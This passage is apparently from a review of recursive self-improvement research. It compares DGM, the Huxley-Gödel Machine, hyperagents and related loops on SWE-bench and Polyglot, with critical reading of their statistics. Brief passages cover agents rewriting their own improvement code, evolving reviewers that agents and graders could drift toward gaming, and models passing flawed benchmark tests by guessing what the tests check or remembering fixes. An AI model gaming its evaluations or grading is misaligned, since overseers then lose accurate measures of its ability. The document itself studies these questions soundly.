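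DGM finished at about the level of Anthropic's simple, human-built scaffold from late 2024, which scored 49% on the full benchmark with the same model. This comparison is even more useful because that scaffold has the same basic parts as DGM's starting agent. The 200 problems may be slightly harder than the rest, since OpenHands scored two points lower on them, but that would make little difference.

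DGM's final agent also makes three separate attempts at each problem, while Anthropic's makes one, so DGM does not appear to have found a more efficient way to use the model.

Anthropic's simple design still took some work. Its engineers tried several ways for the model to specify edits and found string replacement the most reliable. They also tested the tools to see how models misunderstood them, and rewrote the instructions accordingly. For example, models sometimes gave the wrong file path after changing folders, so the engineers changed the tool to require a full path. DGM's starting editor already used full paths, but the loop had to find string replacement itself.

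Zhang and colleagues point out that expert engineers are expensive too, and that DGM found its improvements without human intervention during the run. This fairly defends the method as automation. They also accept that DGM's best agent fell short of the best closed-source systems, and leave open whether a longer run would catch up. On SWE-bench, DGM showed that a loop can recover much of the value of good human engineering from a poor starting point, but it did not show that the loop could exceed that engineering.

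On Polyglot, DGM started below Aider and finished far above it on the 50 exercises used for the comparison. Aider is a popular open-source coding agent that its developers had tested against the benchmark for over a year. The comparison favors DGM somewhat, because the search had used those same exercises to pick its best agent. Aider also had only one attempt at each exercise, instead of the two allowed on the leaderboard.

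### Newer models with almost no scaffold

Newer models soon surpassed DGM's SWE-bench score with much simpler scaffolds. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model a shell as its only tool. SWE-bench's maintainers also use it to compare models on equal terms.

Xia and colleagues also tested a version in which the model can write its own tools while working on a problem. They added tool-making instructions to the prompt and, after each step, a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. The table shows the percentage of all 500 problems that each model solved, with one attempt per problem.

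| Model | Shell only | With self-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

Even the weakest of these models beat DGM's 50.0% with the shell alone. GPT-5-Mini did so at an average cost of four cents per problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues' estimate for testing agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes to nearly $6 per problem. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, since OpenHands scored about the same on the 200 problems as on the 500.

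The self-made tools added only three to five points, while DGM gained 30. DGM's starting agent had one more tool than mini-SWE-agent, so the scaffold seems to matter less for newer models. Epoch AI says in its overview of the benchmark that the scaffold matters as much as the model's raw ability. That fits DGM's results with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet better than it fits these later results.

Making its own tools can also lower a weak model's score. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14%, because it misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on the same problems rose from 62% to 76%. STOP had a similar problem with GPT-3.5, which often damaged the program it was supposed to improve.

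Scaffold improvement can still be useful despite these results. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models allow simpler scaffolds on existing coding benchmarks, but they argue that a model cannot replace everything a scaffold provides. They give external memory and running several lines of work in parallel as examples, and expect such features to matter more on harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a poor test of this because most of its problems are small.

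### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now close to the maximum. Digital Applied (2026), citing the technical document Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June, reports scores of 95% for that model and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Progress had seemed to be leveling off earlier in the year. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.4%, only half a point higher than Opus 4.5.

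Scores this high are difficult to interpret. OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. If none of those could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. A model that scores 95% has passed at least 57 of the flawed problems. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the original fix, or some of the problems may have been solvable after all. Memory certainly plays some part. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of Django.

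When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents identified 200 of the 731 public problems as broken, and that human engineers identified 249. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

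In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without a published audit that lists any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and gives a second score on a cleaner set of problems. DGM's apparent gain shrank by almost a third in a retest on the full Polyglot benchmark, which shows the value of a second score.

Developers have begun to use other tests. When the company Cognition released a new coding model in November 2026, the comparison table in its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) listed five coding benchmarks, none of them SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on one of these, FrontierCode 2.0, at 47.3%.

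*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents another new benchmark, made up of 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for large, unfamiliar projects in 11 languages. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in every one of its five attempts. Pigott has released 24 tasks and kept the other 76 private so that future models cannot learn the answers in training.

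## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the choice of which agent to build on

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a loop that chooses which agent to modify next based on how well each agent's descendants have done, not on the agent's own benchmark score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues presented it in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (October 2025). The team includes Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine. HGM starts from the same agent as DGM and also keeps an archive, but it chooses parents and tests agents differently.

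SICA always builds on its top scorer, and DGM favors high scorers that have few children. Both rules make sense only if an agent that does well on a benchmark is also likely to have good descendants.

### How well scores predict descendants

Wang and colleagues ran SICA, DGM and HGM, each of which produced a family tree of agents. For each agent, they compared the highest score among its descendants with the number the loop had used to judge the agent. That number is the agent's own score in SICA and DGM, and an average over the agent's whole line in HGM. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The main figures give more weight to agents with more tests, and the figures in brackets weight all agents equally.

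| Loop | SWE-bench Verified (60 problems) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| DGM | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| HGM | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

A correlation of 0.29 means that the agents' own scores account for about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' scores. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to about 20%. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a 2026 review of the evidence for claims of recursive self-improvement, cites this mismatch to illustrate the difference between solving tasks and improving agents.

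Noise probably explains part of the mismatch. A score on 60 problems has a standard error of about six points, and many agents in an archive differ by less than that. An agent's measured score would therefore be an imperfect guide to its descendants' performance even if its true ability were a perfect one. HGM's estimate combines test results from many related agents, so it may predict better simply because it uses more data.

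The number of descendants matters too, since the best of twenty will usually outscore the best of two. The measure therefore partly reflects how often the loop chose an agent as a parent. The comparison is also uneven because HGM's correlations must come from agents with at least two children. Wang and colleagues calculated HGM's estimate without the agent itself or the branch containing its best descendant, to avoid using the outcome they were predicting, and this leaves an agent with only one child without an estimate.

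High-scoring descendants also don't prove that the first agent was good at modifying agents. If it had an excellent editing tool, its descendants would inherit the tool and score well even if the first agent was poor at modifying agents.

### Clade metaproductivity

Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, a term that Wang and colleagues take from the biologist Julian Huxley. Their clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected quality of the best agent that a clade will contain when the search ends:

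CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over all agents a′ in the clade of a in the final tree

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ would solve. The expectation E is taken over the ways the rest of the search could go under the loop's rules. By this measure, an agent that solves 40% of tasks is a better choice than one that solves 50% if its descendants are likely to reach 60% and the other's are likely to stall at 52%.

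Nobody can calculate this expectation, so HGM estimates it from the tests already run:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose an agent has solved 4 of 10 problems, its only child 12 of 20, and its only grandchild 20 of 30. The agent's own score is 40%, but its estimated CMP is 36/60, or 60%.

The estimate is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best agent in the clade. HGM narrows the gap by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. Still, a clade with one excellent agent and many bad ones can get a low estimate. The estimate is also based on an agent's existing descendants, which may not resemble its future ones.

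### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts, and there are no rewards along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on earlier events.
- The machine knows the utility function completely.
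- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this setting, the Gödel machine has a parent and a new child and must keep one of them. The one it keeps produces the next child, and this continues until the budget runs out. The machine can never return to an agent it has rejected, so its final agent will belong to the clade of the one it keeps. The CMP of the kept agent is therefore the expected quality of the final result. A Gödel machine would search for a proof that the child has the higher CMP. A program that already had both CMPs could just compare them and keep the parent in a tie.

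The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources and that the true CMP is available, which removes much of what made the original machine impractical. It also does not limit how much worse a program will do if it uses HGM's estimate instead. The theorem gives a good reason to try to estimate CMP, but it does not show that HGM's choices are close to optimal.

### Choosing with small counts

A clade that has solved two of two problems has a perfect record, but two results are weak evidence. HGM deals with this by Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. For each agent, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution:

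Beta( τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f) )

Here s and f are the clade's successes and failures, and τ starts at 1. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The distribution covers solve rates between 0 and 1, is centered near the observed rate, and narrows as results accumulate. With no results, every rate is equally likely.

Suppose one clade has 29 successes and 19 failures, and another has one success and one failure. Their distributions have means of 60% and 50%, but the second is so wide that it produces the higher draw about 35% of the time. If the second clade had 24 successes and 24 failures, its mean would still be 50%, but it would produce the higher draw only about 15% of the time. The program gives clades with few results a reasonable chance and gradually abandons those that keep failing.

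The value of τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so it reaches 2 halfway through the search and 10 when a tenth is left. The increase narrows all the distributions. With τ at 10, the clade with one success and one failure would win about 11% of the time, compared with 35% at the start.

HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses the agent's own successes and failures instead of its clade's. It assigns one problem at a time, so it can rarely test an agent again after a few failures, whereas DGM gives every new agent at least ten problems. HGM creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, with an average of under 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

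When the budget runs out, the program picks its final agent by a low percentile of the Beta distribution, which penalizes uncertainty. At the first percentile, for example, an agent that has solved three of three problems gets 32%, while one that has solved 40 of 60 gets 52%.

Running many tests in parallel introduces a bias, because easy problems tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten problems and then do much worse. The bias had almost disappeared by 50 tests per agent, but most agents in an 800-test search never get that many.

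### HGM's results

Wang and colleagues gave each loop 800 tests and the same starting agent. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 modified the agents and GPT-5 mini solved the problems. On Polyglot, two open models from the Qwen3-Coder family did the same two jobs. The table shows the score of each loop's final agent and the processor time reserved for the search.

| Loop | SWE-bench Verified (60 problems) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
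|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Failed partway | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 tests because its prompts had become too long for the model.

HGM's agent solved 34 of 60 problems (56.7%), two more than DGM's. The Polyglot percentages match scores out of 59 exercises, and HGM's agent again leads by two. These same problems also guided the searches. A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance, so the scores give little reason to prefer HGM's way of choosing parents.

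The saving in time is much larger, but it may have little to do with CMP. HGM starts a new test or modification as soon as a processor is free, so it spends less time waiting. Wang and colleagues changed the choice of parents, the allocation of tests and the scheduling together, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

### The comparison with human-built agents

In a larger run, HGM used all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. The starting agent had only a shell and solved 53.2% of the problems with GPT-5 mini. The final agent solved 61.4%, more than any human-built agent using that model on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time.

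HGM's agent has a small margin over simple human designs. In Xia and colleagues' tests, mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8% with the same model, or 63.0% when it made its own tools. HGM's agent scored between the two, even though its search had used all 500 problems.

SWE-bench Lite is a fairer test, because 207 of its 300 problems are not in SWE-bench Verified. On those 207, HGM's agent solved 83 with GPT-5 mini. SWE-agent, the best human-built system with officially checked results, solved 82 with the same model. HGM's starting agent solved 72. The search produced an agent about as good as a leading human design, which supports the paper's claim of "human-level" performance in that sense. The improvement of 11 problems over the starting agent is only a little over one standard error if the two results are independent.

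With GPT-5, HGM's agent solved 101 of the 207, and SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 100. This comparison is less informative about the scaffold because the models differ.

Wang and colleagues also looked through the code the agents had written. One agent had changed its routine so that a single instruction to modify itself led to several modifications in a row. Others saved a record of each change in a file among their own code, so later records included changes to earlier records. Wang and colleagues found the resulting files very hard to follow.

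### A repeated test on held-out tasks

Darzi, Balija and He (2026) later tested the selection rule more carefully in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. They ran each method twelve times in each of four settings, which paired two models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o) with two benchmarks (Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems). The starting scaffold was just a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once.

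On Polyglot, 64 exercises were used to guide the search and choose the final agent, 16 were used for calibration, and the remaining 145 were held out. Each method was limited to 9,280 tests. With HGM's rule, the search used all of them to test the starting scaffold and 144 new versions on each of the 64 exercises.

Darzi and colleagues designed the experiment to try out their own method for predicting how good an edit is before testing it. Their predictor combines the parent's score with eight numbers derived from the text of the edit. HGM's rule cannot make such predictions, because it gives every agent with no results the same distribution, whatever the agent's code contains. To fit the predictor, they first tested 96 edits in a calibration stage. The best of those edits is a useful baseline because it shows what a shallow search can find. The table gives average scores on held-out tasks.

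| Agent | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 57.4% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| Best calibration edit | 60.6% | 24.2% | 85.1% | 82.8% |
| HGM's rule | 64.0% | 25.7% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| Edit predictor | 65.2% | 28.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, HGM's rule gained 6.6 points, nearly five times the standard error estimated from variation between runs. The best calibration edit achieved about half of that gain, and between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain from HGM's rule across the four settings.

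The held-out exercises make this better evidence than a score on search tasks, since any luck in picking the best of 145 agents does not carry over to them. The repeated runs matter just as much, because a single run of each method cannot establish which is better. With HGM's rule, the standard deviation between runs in this setting was 3.9 points, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by more than the 3.4 points that separated HGM from DGM in the original experiment.

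The advantage over the best calibration edit is less certain. It is 3.4 points on Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two standard errors, and the paper doesn't test the difference directly. The baseline was also weaker because each calibration edit was judged on four attempts at the same 16 exercises, which is a poorer basis for choosing than one attempt at each of 64 exercises. Calibration edits were at most two steps from the starting scaffold, whereas HGM's rule could build longer sequences of edits, so some of its advantage may come from accumulating changes.

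The experiment does not establish whether judging agents by their descendants is the part of HGM that helps. Darzi and colleagues did not include DGM's rule for choosing parents, and they used a simplified version of HGM in which τ stays at 1 and every new agent gets the full set of tests. They also describe the rule inconsistently, sometimes as using the results of an agent's clade and sometimes only the agent's own. The model appears to write each edit directly from a short instruction, without using the scaffold under revision, so the results concern search more than self-reference.

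### Ranking edits with a judge

Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search, or SIFT, uses a language model to compare agents before the expensive tests finish. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), who describe it in a paper of the same name, have the judge read the code of a new agent and up to ten strong earlier ones. In each pair, the judge picks the better agent. The program then fits a strength θ to every agent so that the chance of agent i beating agent j is

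θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

It favors parents that rank high in both strength and test score and that it has not chosen often. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot exercises costs about $6.

With o3-mini solving the exercises, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 modifications, at a cost of about $150. DGM had reached 30.7% after 80 modifications. Three repeat runs of SIFT scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The judge seems to have helped, since SIFT scored 29.8% without it, but it was a much newer and stronger model than any in DGM.

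Fu and colleagues also found a misleading search score on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent with the highest search score had solved 19 of 50 tasks, but over three runs of the full benchmark it averaged 25.0 tasks, one fewer than the starting agent. The agent the judge rated highest had solved 18 of 50 in the search and averaged 32.7 on the full benchmark. The judge had noticed from the code alone that the top scorer's main new feature, a routine for checking its work, was off by default. This was one search, but it supports Wang and colleagues' warning about building on the top scorer.

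*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a paper from November 2026, examines the more radical possibility that agents could decide which changes to keep without testing candidates on any tasks.

### Comparing agents and sharing between branches

Other successors give an agent more information before it modifies itself. DGM and HGM show it one failed attempt at one problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent may see its attempts at two different tasks and look for a common weakness. If it failed a task, it may also see how an agent from another branch handled the same task.

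Suppose a task depends on four parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty. If the task fails, any of the four could be the cause. If the same fault makes a second task fail, and the two tasks share only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, comparing tasks raises the chance of fixing the right part if the evidence is sound.

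With 200 tests and the same open Qwen model, the Mendel system solved 47 of the 60 SWE-bench problems, compared with 44 for HGM and 41 for the starting agent. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where Mendel scored 93.2%, HGM 77.9% and the starting agent 50.8%. Each agent's Polyglot scaffold was then run unchanged on a sample of SWE-bench Pro. HGM's large gain on Polyglot did not carry over, as its agent scored 13.3% and the starting agent 16.7%. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%.

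The ablations are harder to interpret. With comparisons between branches removed, the Mendel system still compares an agent's own attempts, but it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below HGM, which makes neither comparison. Either comparing an agent's own attempts helps little by itself, or scores vary enough between runs to hide the benefit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeat runs.

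*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) shares more information between branches. The program chooses two parents that score well and solve somewhat different tasks. Each parent receives the other's past code changes and a record of one of its failures before modifying itself. The paper reports a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a loop modelled on DGM that produced the same number of agents. The best agent combined eight of the nine most useful tools found in the search, while the other loop's best agent had five. A full run of either loop cost about $13,000.

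Much of the 51-point rise may come from a better model. Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through. Xia and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.6% with only a shell, almost the same as the final evolved agent. Both loops switched models at the same point, so the comparison between them is fairer. But the two agents may have been tested on different sets of problems, because 71.0% is a possible score on 500 problems but not on 60, and 56.7% is possible on 60 but not on 500.

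### Evolving the evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) combines HGM's search with evaluators that also change. It is named after the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search is divided into periods, and in each one a fixed AI reviewer grades the agents' work while the program develops rival reviewers. A rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known verdicts, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. The program then deletes the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because they aren't comparable with the new reviewer's grades.

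For coding, the reviewer's grades supplement ordinary tests. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen agent scored 82.1% with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. An agent produced by a version of HGM with a fixed evaluator scored 75.0%, and the same model scored 68.8% with mini-SWE-agent. On Polyglot, the Red Queen agent had a smaller lead, 71.7% to 69.9%, but its search used fewer tokens.

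The method can also work where no automatic test exists. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the scientific papers written by agents trained by this search, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator version, which used similar resources for its search. No human reviewers took part, and one of the four AI reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent had a slightly higher average grade than a human-designed system but earned full marks on fewer attempts (48.3% against 55.0%).

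If the reviewer changes, agents and reviewers may drift together towards work that only they rate highly. Iacob and colleagues guard against this with the fixed examples and a fixed rule for replacing reviewers. Because of these safeguards, the system only partly meets Chen and colleagues' standard for open-ended self-improvement, which rules out a fixed external measure.

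## Hyperagents: letting the system rewrite how it improves itself

A hyperagent is a single program that contains both a task agent and a meta-agent, and the meta-agent can rewrite any of it, including itself. Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hyperagents* (March 2026), a paper from Meta and several universities with the same lead author as the DGM paper. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps DGM's archive but removes the fixed step for choosing what to change. In one experiment, they also measured the meta-agent separately from the agents it produces.

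### The step that DGM could not edit

In DGM, o1 diagnoses failures using a prompt that the researchers wrote and no agent can change. Adding another agent to improve the diagnosis step would lead to an infinite regress, because that agent would also be fixed and need its own improver. A hyperagent avoids this regress because the part that makes improvements belongs to the program it edits.

DGM creates a child by the formula c = p(p, request). In DGM-H, the parent p receives the archive of earlier agents and their test results instead of a request:

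c = p(p, archive)

The parent's meta-agent chooses a change and makes it. It might alter the task agent's prompt, or it might alter how it looks for problems, which would affect every later change in that lineage.

The starting hyperagent is simple. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. Its meta-agent sends the model a one-sentence prompt telling it to modify any part of the code at a given location. The program also supplies the location of past test results and the number of rounds left, but the printed prompt includes neither.

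The meta-agent has better tools than DGM's first agent had. Its editor can already show part of a file, replace an exact string and undo an edit. Self-reference may have helped DGM mainly by replacing a poor editor, which DGM-H did not need to do.

The system cannot change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. That rule resembles DGM's, except that the midpoint of its S-shaped curve is the average of the three best scores in the archive, while DGM's is always 50%. If two agents have equally many children, one that scores 90% gets only about 3% more selection weight than one that scores 80% under DGM's midpoint, but almost twice the weight when the midpoint is 90%.

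### No advantage in coding

On Polyglot, DGM-H used the same models as DGM and ran for the same 80 rounds. Its median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% (95% confidence interval 30.0% to 38.0%) on the 50 search exercises. On the full benchmark, it rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1% to 28.0%), or from about 19 exercises to 60. The original DGM finished at 38.0% on the search exercises and 30.7% on the full benchmark.

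Making the improvement procedure editable therefore did not produce a better coding agent. DGM-H gained slightly more than DGM on the full benchmark, 18.3 points to 16.5, but it started from a lower score. Zhang and colleagues stress that DGM-H roughly matched DGM without a diagnosis step designed for coding. This also suggests that DGM's fixed diagnosis step did not limit its performance on these exercises, since removing the step did not raise the score.

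### Reviewing papers and training robots

The case for hyperagents is stronger outside coding, where being good at the task doesn't necessarily help an agent edit its own code. In one of the new tasks, paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. Its score is the share of decisions it predicts correctly.

The other task is to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. A reward function scores the robot's movements, and the robot learns by trial and error to raise that score. During the search, the agent has to write rewards that teach the robot to walk forward. In the final test, it has to write rewards that teach the robot to get its torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly teaches the robot to stand tall. Jumping gets the torso higher, but a good reward then has to encourage the robot to crouch first, which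 briefly lowers the torso.

Each run lasted 100 rounds and covered both tasks, with parents chosen by their average score. GPT-4o reviewed the papers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the reward functions and made all the modifications. A run used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them for modification. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

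| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H, fixed meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
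| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much the reviewing improved. GPT-4o could judge papers from the start, but the first agent did not return its verdicts in the format the scoring program required. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and got 49% of the decisions right, so a constant answer in the correct format scores about 0.5, and only the remaining 0.2 or so reflects better judgment. GPT-4o may also have memorized some of the decisions, which are public, and the experiment does not control for this.

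The version with a fixed meta-agent still had a median of 0.0, so in at least three of its five runs, 100 rounds of editing did not fix even the format. The one-sentence prompt probably explains much of this failure. It does not direct the model to past results, and a meta-agent that never reads them cannot detect that the format is wrong. In DGM-H, the meta-agents learned to read the results before making changes.

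Self-reference made a large difference here, but an engineer might have achieved much of the same gain by adding one sentence to the prompt. The customized DGM supports this reading. Its handwritten diagnosis prompt includes test results and task descriptions, and its scores do not differ statistically significantly from DGM-H's.

On the robot task, the customized DGM's median equals the score of the simple reward that makes the robot stand tall. DGM-H's median is only 0.024 higher, yet its reward functions almost always made the robot jump. In one run, an important change was adding a list of the simulator's valid variables. Earlier agents' reward functions had often failed because they used variables that did not exist.

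### Improvement@k

All of these scores measure task agents. To measure a meta-agent, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta-agent M gets a starting task agent A and may generate up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. Then

imp@k(M, A) = test score of the best new task agent − test score of A

The researchers pick the best agent by its score on a separate validation set, so a lucky test result cannot affect the choice. They also hold the meta-agent M constant. If a change alters M, the program restores the original before the next round, so the measure reflects M's initial ability rather than anything it learns along the way.

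Two meta-agents with the same A, k and model can then be compared directly. A version with a higher imp@k than its ancestor is better at improving task agents. A higher coding score would be evidence of this only if good coders were also good improvers.

The metric gives equal weight to gains of the same size, although raising a score from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than raising it from 0 to 0.1. Comparisons between meta-agents that start from different task agents can therefore be misleading.

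### The transfer test

The test task was grading olympiad mathematics, which the earlier runs had not touched. The benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet again made the modifications.

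The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots. They judged candidates by their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. An agent's growth score is the average of its descendants' gains over it, with each gain multiplied by 0.6 for every generation that separates them. If an agent's child, grandchild and great-grandchild score 10, 20 and 30 points more than it does, the discounted gains are 6, 7.2 and about 6.5, and the growth score is their average, about 6.6. The discount favors agents that lead to improvements within a few generations.

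They then ran 50 rounds from each of four starting points. To separate the two halves of a hyperagent, they went through its history of code changes and removed those that affected one half. The table shows the lowest, median and highest imp@50 among the five runs from each starting point.

| Transferred part | Lowest run | Median run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
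| Task agent only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The initial meta-agent typically produced no gain in 50 rounds, while the full transferred hyperagent gained 0.630 and the transferred meta-agent alone gained 0.620. Every run with only the meta-agent transferred beat every run with nothing transferred, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times if the transfer made no difference.

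This is the most direct evidence in the record that a meta-agent became better at improving agents. The old and new meta-agents worked on the same task agent, with the same model and the same number of rounds, in a subject new to both. Better task-solving code cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had removed it. Agents from the customized DGM had a median imp@50 of 0.0 when moved to mathematics in a similar way.

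*FreeEvolve* (2026) draws the same distinction in its survey of related work. Most studies, including DGM's, test whether what a search produces works on new tasks or with new models, whereas hyperagents carry over the mechanism that makes improvements. *FreeEvolve* also mentions AIDE², which tests an evolved optimizer on new tasks. STOP's improver also transferred to new tasks, though much of its gain may have come from extra attempts.

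Extra computation could also play a part. Each round gives one opportunity to create a new agent but doesn't fix the amount of computation, so an evolved meta-agent may call the model more often, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared the meta-agents with equal computation.

The starting score of 0.0 is again due to the output format. According to the notes in one evolved grader, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks, so an agent that gave every solution 7 points would score roughly 0.35. The transferred meta-agents scored well above that, so they improved the grading itself as well as the format. But they were compared with an improver that could make hardly any progress. The test did not include a meta-agent written by a competent engineer, so it cannot show whether the evolved ones were better than an ordinary human design.

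### What the meta-agents added

The evolved meta-agents acquired several features for tracking their own work. One is a performance tracker, which saves each generation's score and compares the average of the latest five scores with the average of the previous five. Another is persistent memory, a file of notes that later generations can read and extend.

The notes contain diagnoses and recommendations as well as scores. According to one entry, generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced at 61%, so the two should be combined. According to a later entry, generation 66 had fallen to 52% and was accepting 94% of papers because the previous version had overcorrected. The next change restored explicit grounds for rejection.

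Other additions included a check for agents that give nearly every paper the same verdict, and advice that depends on how many rounds are left. The meta-agent's instructions encourage fundamental changes when more than five rounds remain, and recommend bug fixes and small adjustments near the end.

Zhang and colleagues credit the successful transfer to such features and point out that nobody asked for them. The explanation is plausible, since a record of past attempts is useful in any subject. But they did not repeat the test without the tracker or the memory, so the contribution of each is unknown. Reading the latest results may have mattered more than either. The features are also standard in human-built loops. SICA's program, for example, gave its meta-agent an archive of results from the first iteration.

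The meta-agent does not always change itself when it has the chance. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) found that a hyperagent system with permission to edit its entire codebase kept no changes to its own improver. Other systems in the study had explicit permission to evolve their improvers, and 20.5% to 45.2% of the changes they kept were of this kind. One of these systems scored 1.326 on held-out tasks, compared with 1.207 for a version with a fixed improver, which suggests that an editable improver can help.

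### Does the head start grow?

Recursive self-improvement requires that a better meta-agent also be better at producing its successors. If that holds, a head start should tend to grow. To check whether it does, Zhang and colleagues ran DGM-H for 200 rounds on mathematics grading with self-modification on, starting some runs from the transferred hyperagents and others from the initial one.

The transferred hyperagents led to a median score of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for the initial hyperagent. The difference is not statistically significant, though the researchers emphasize that the transferred hyperagents had the higher median and that progress is harder at higher scores. Even so, the initial hyperagent nearly caught up, despite starting with almost no ability to improve anything. Within 200 rounds, DGM-H could apparently rediscover the skills that had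 transferred so well.

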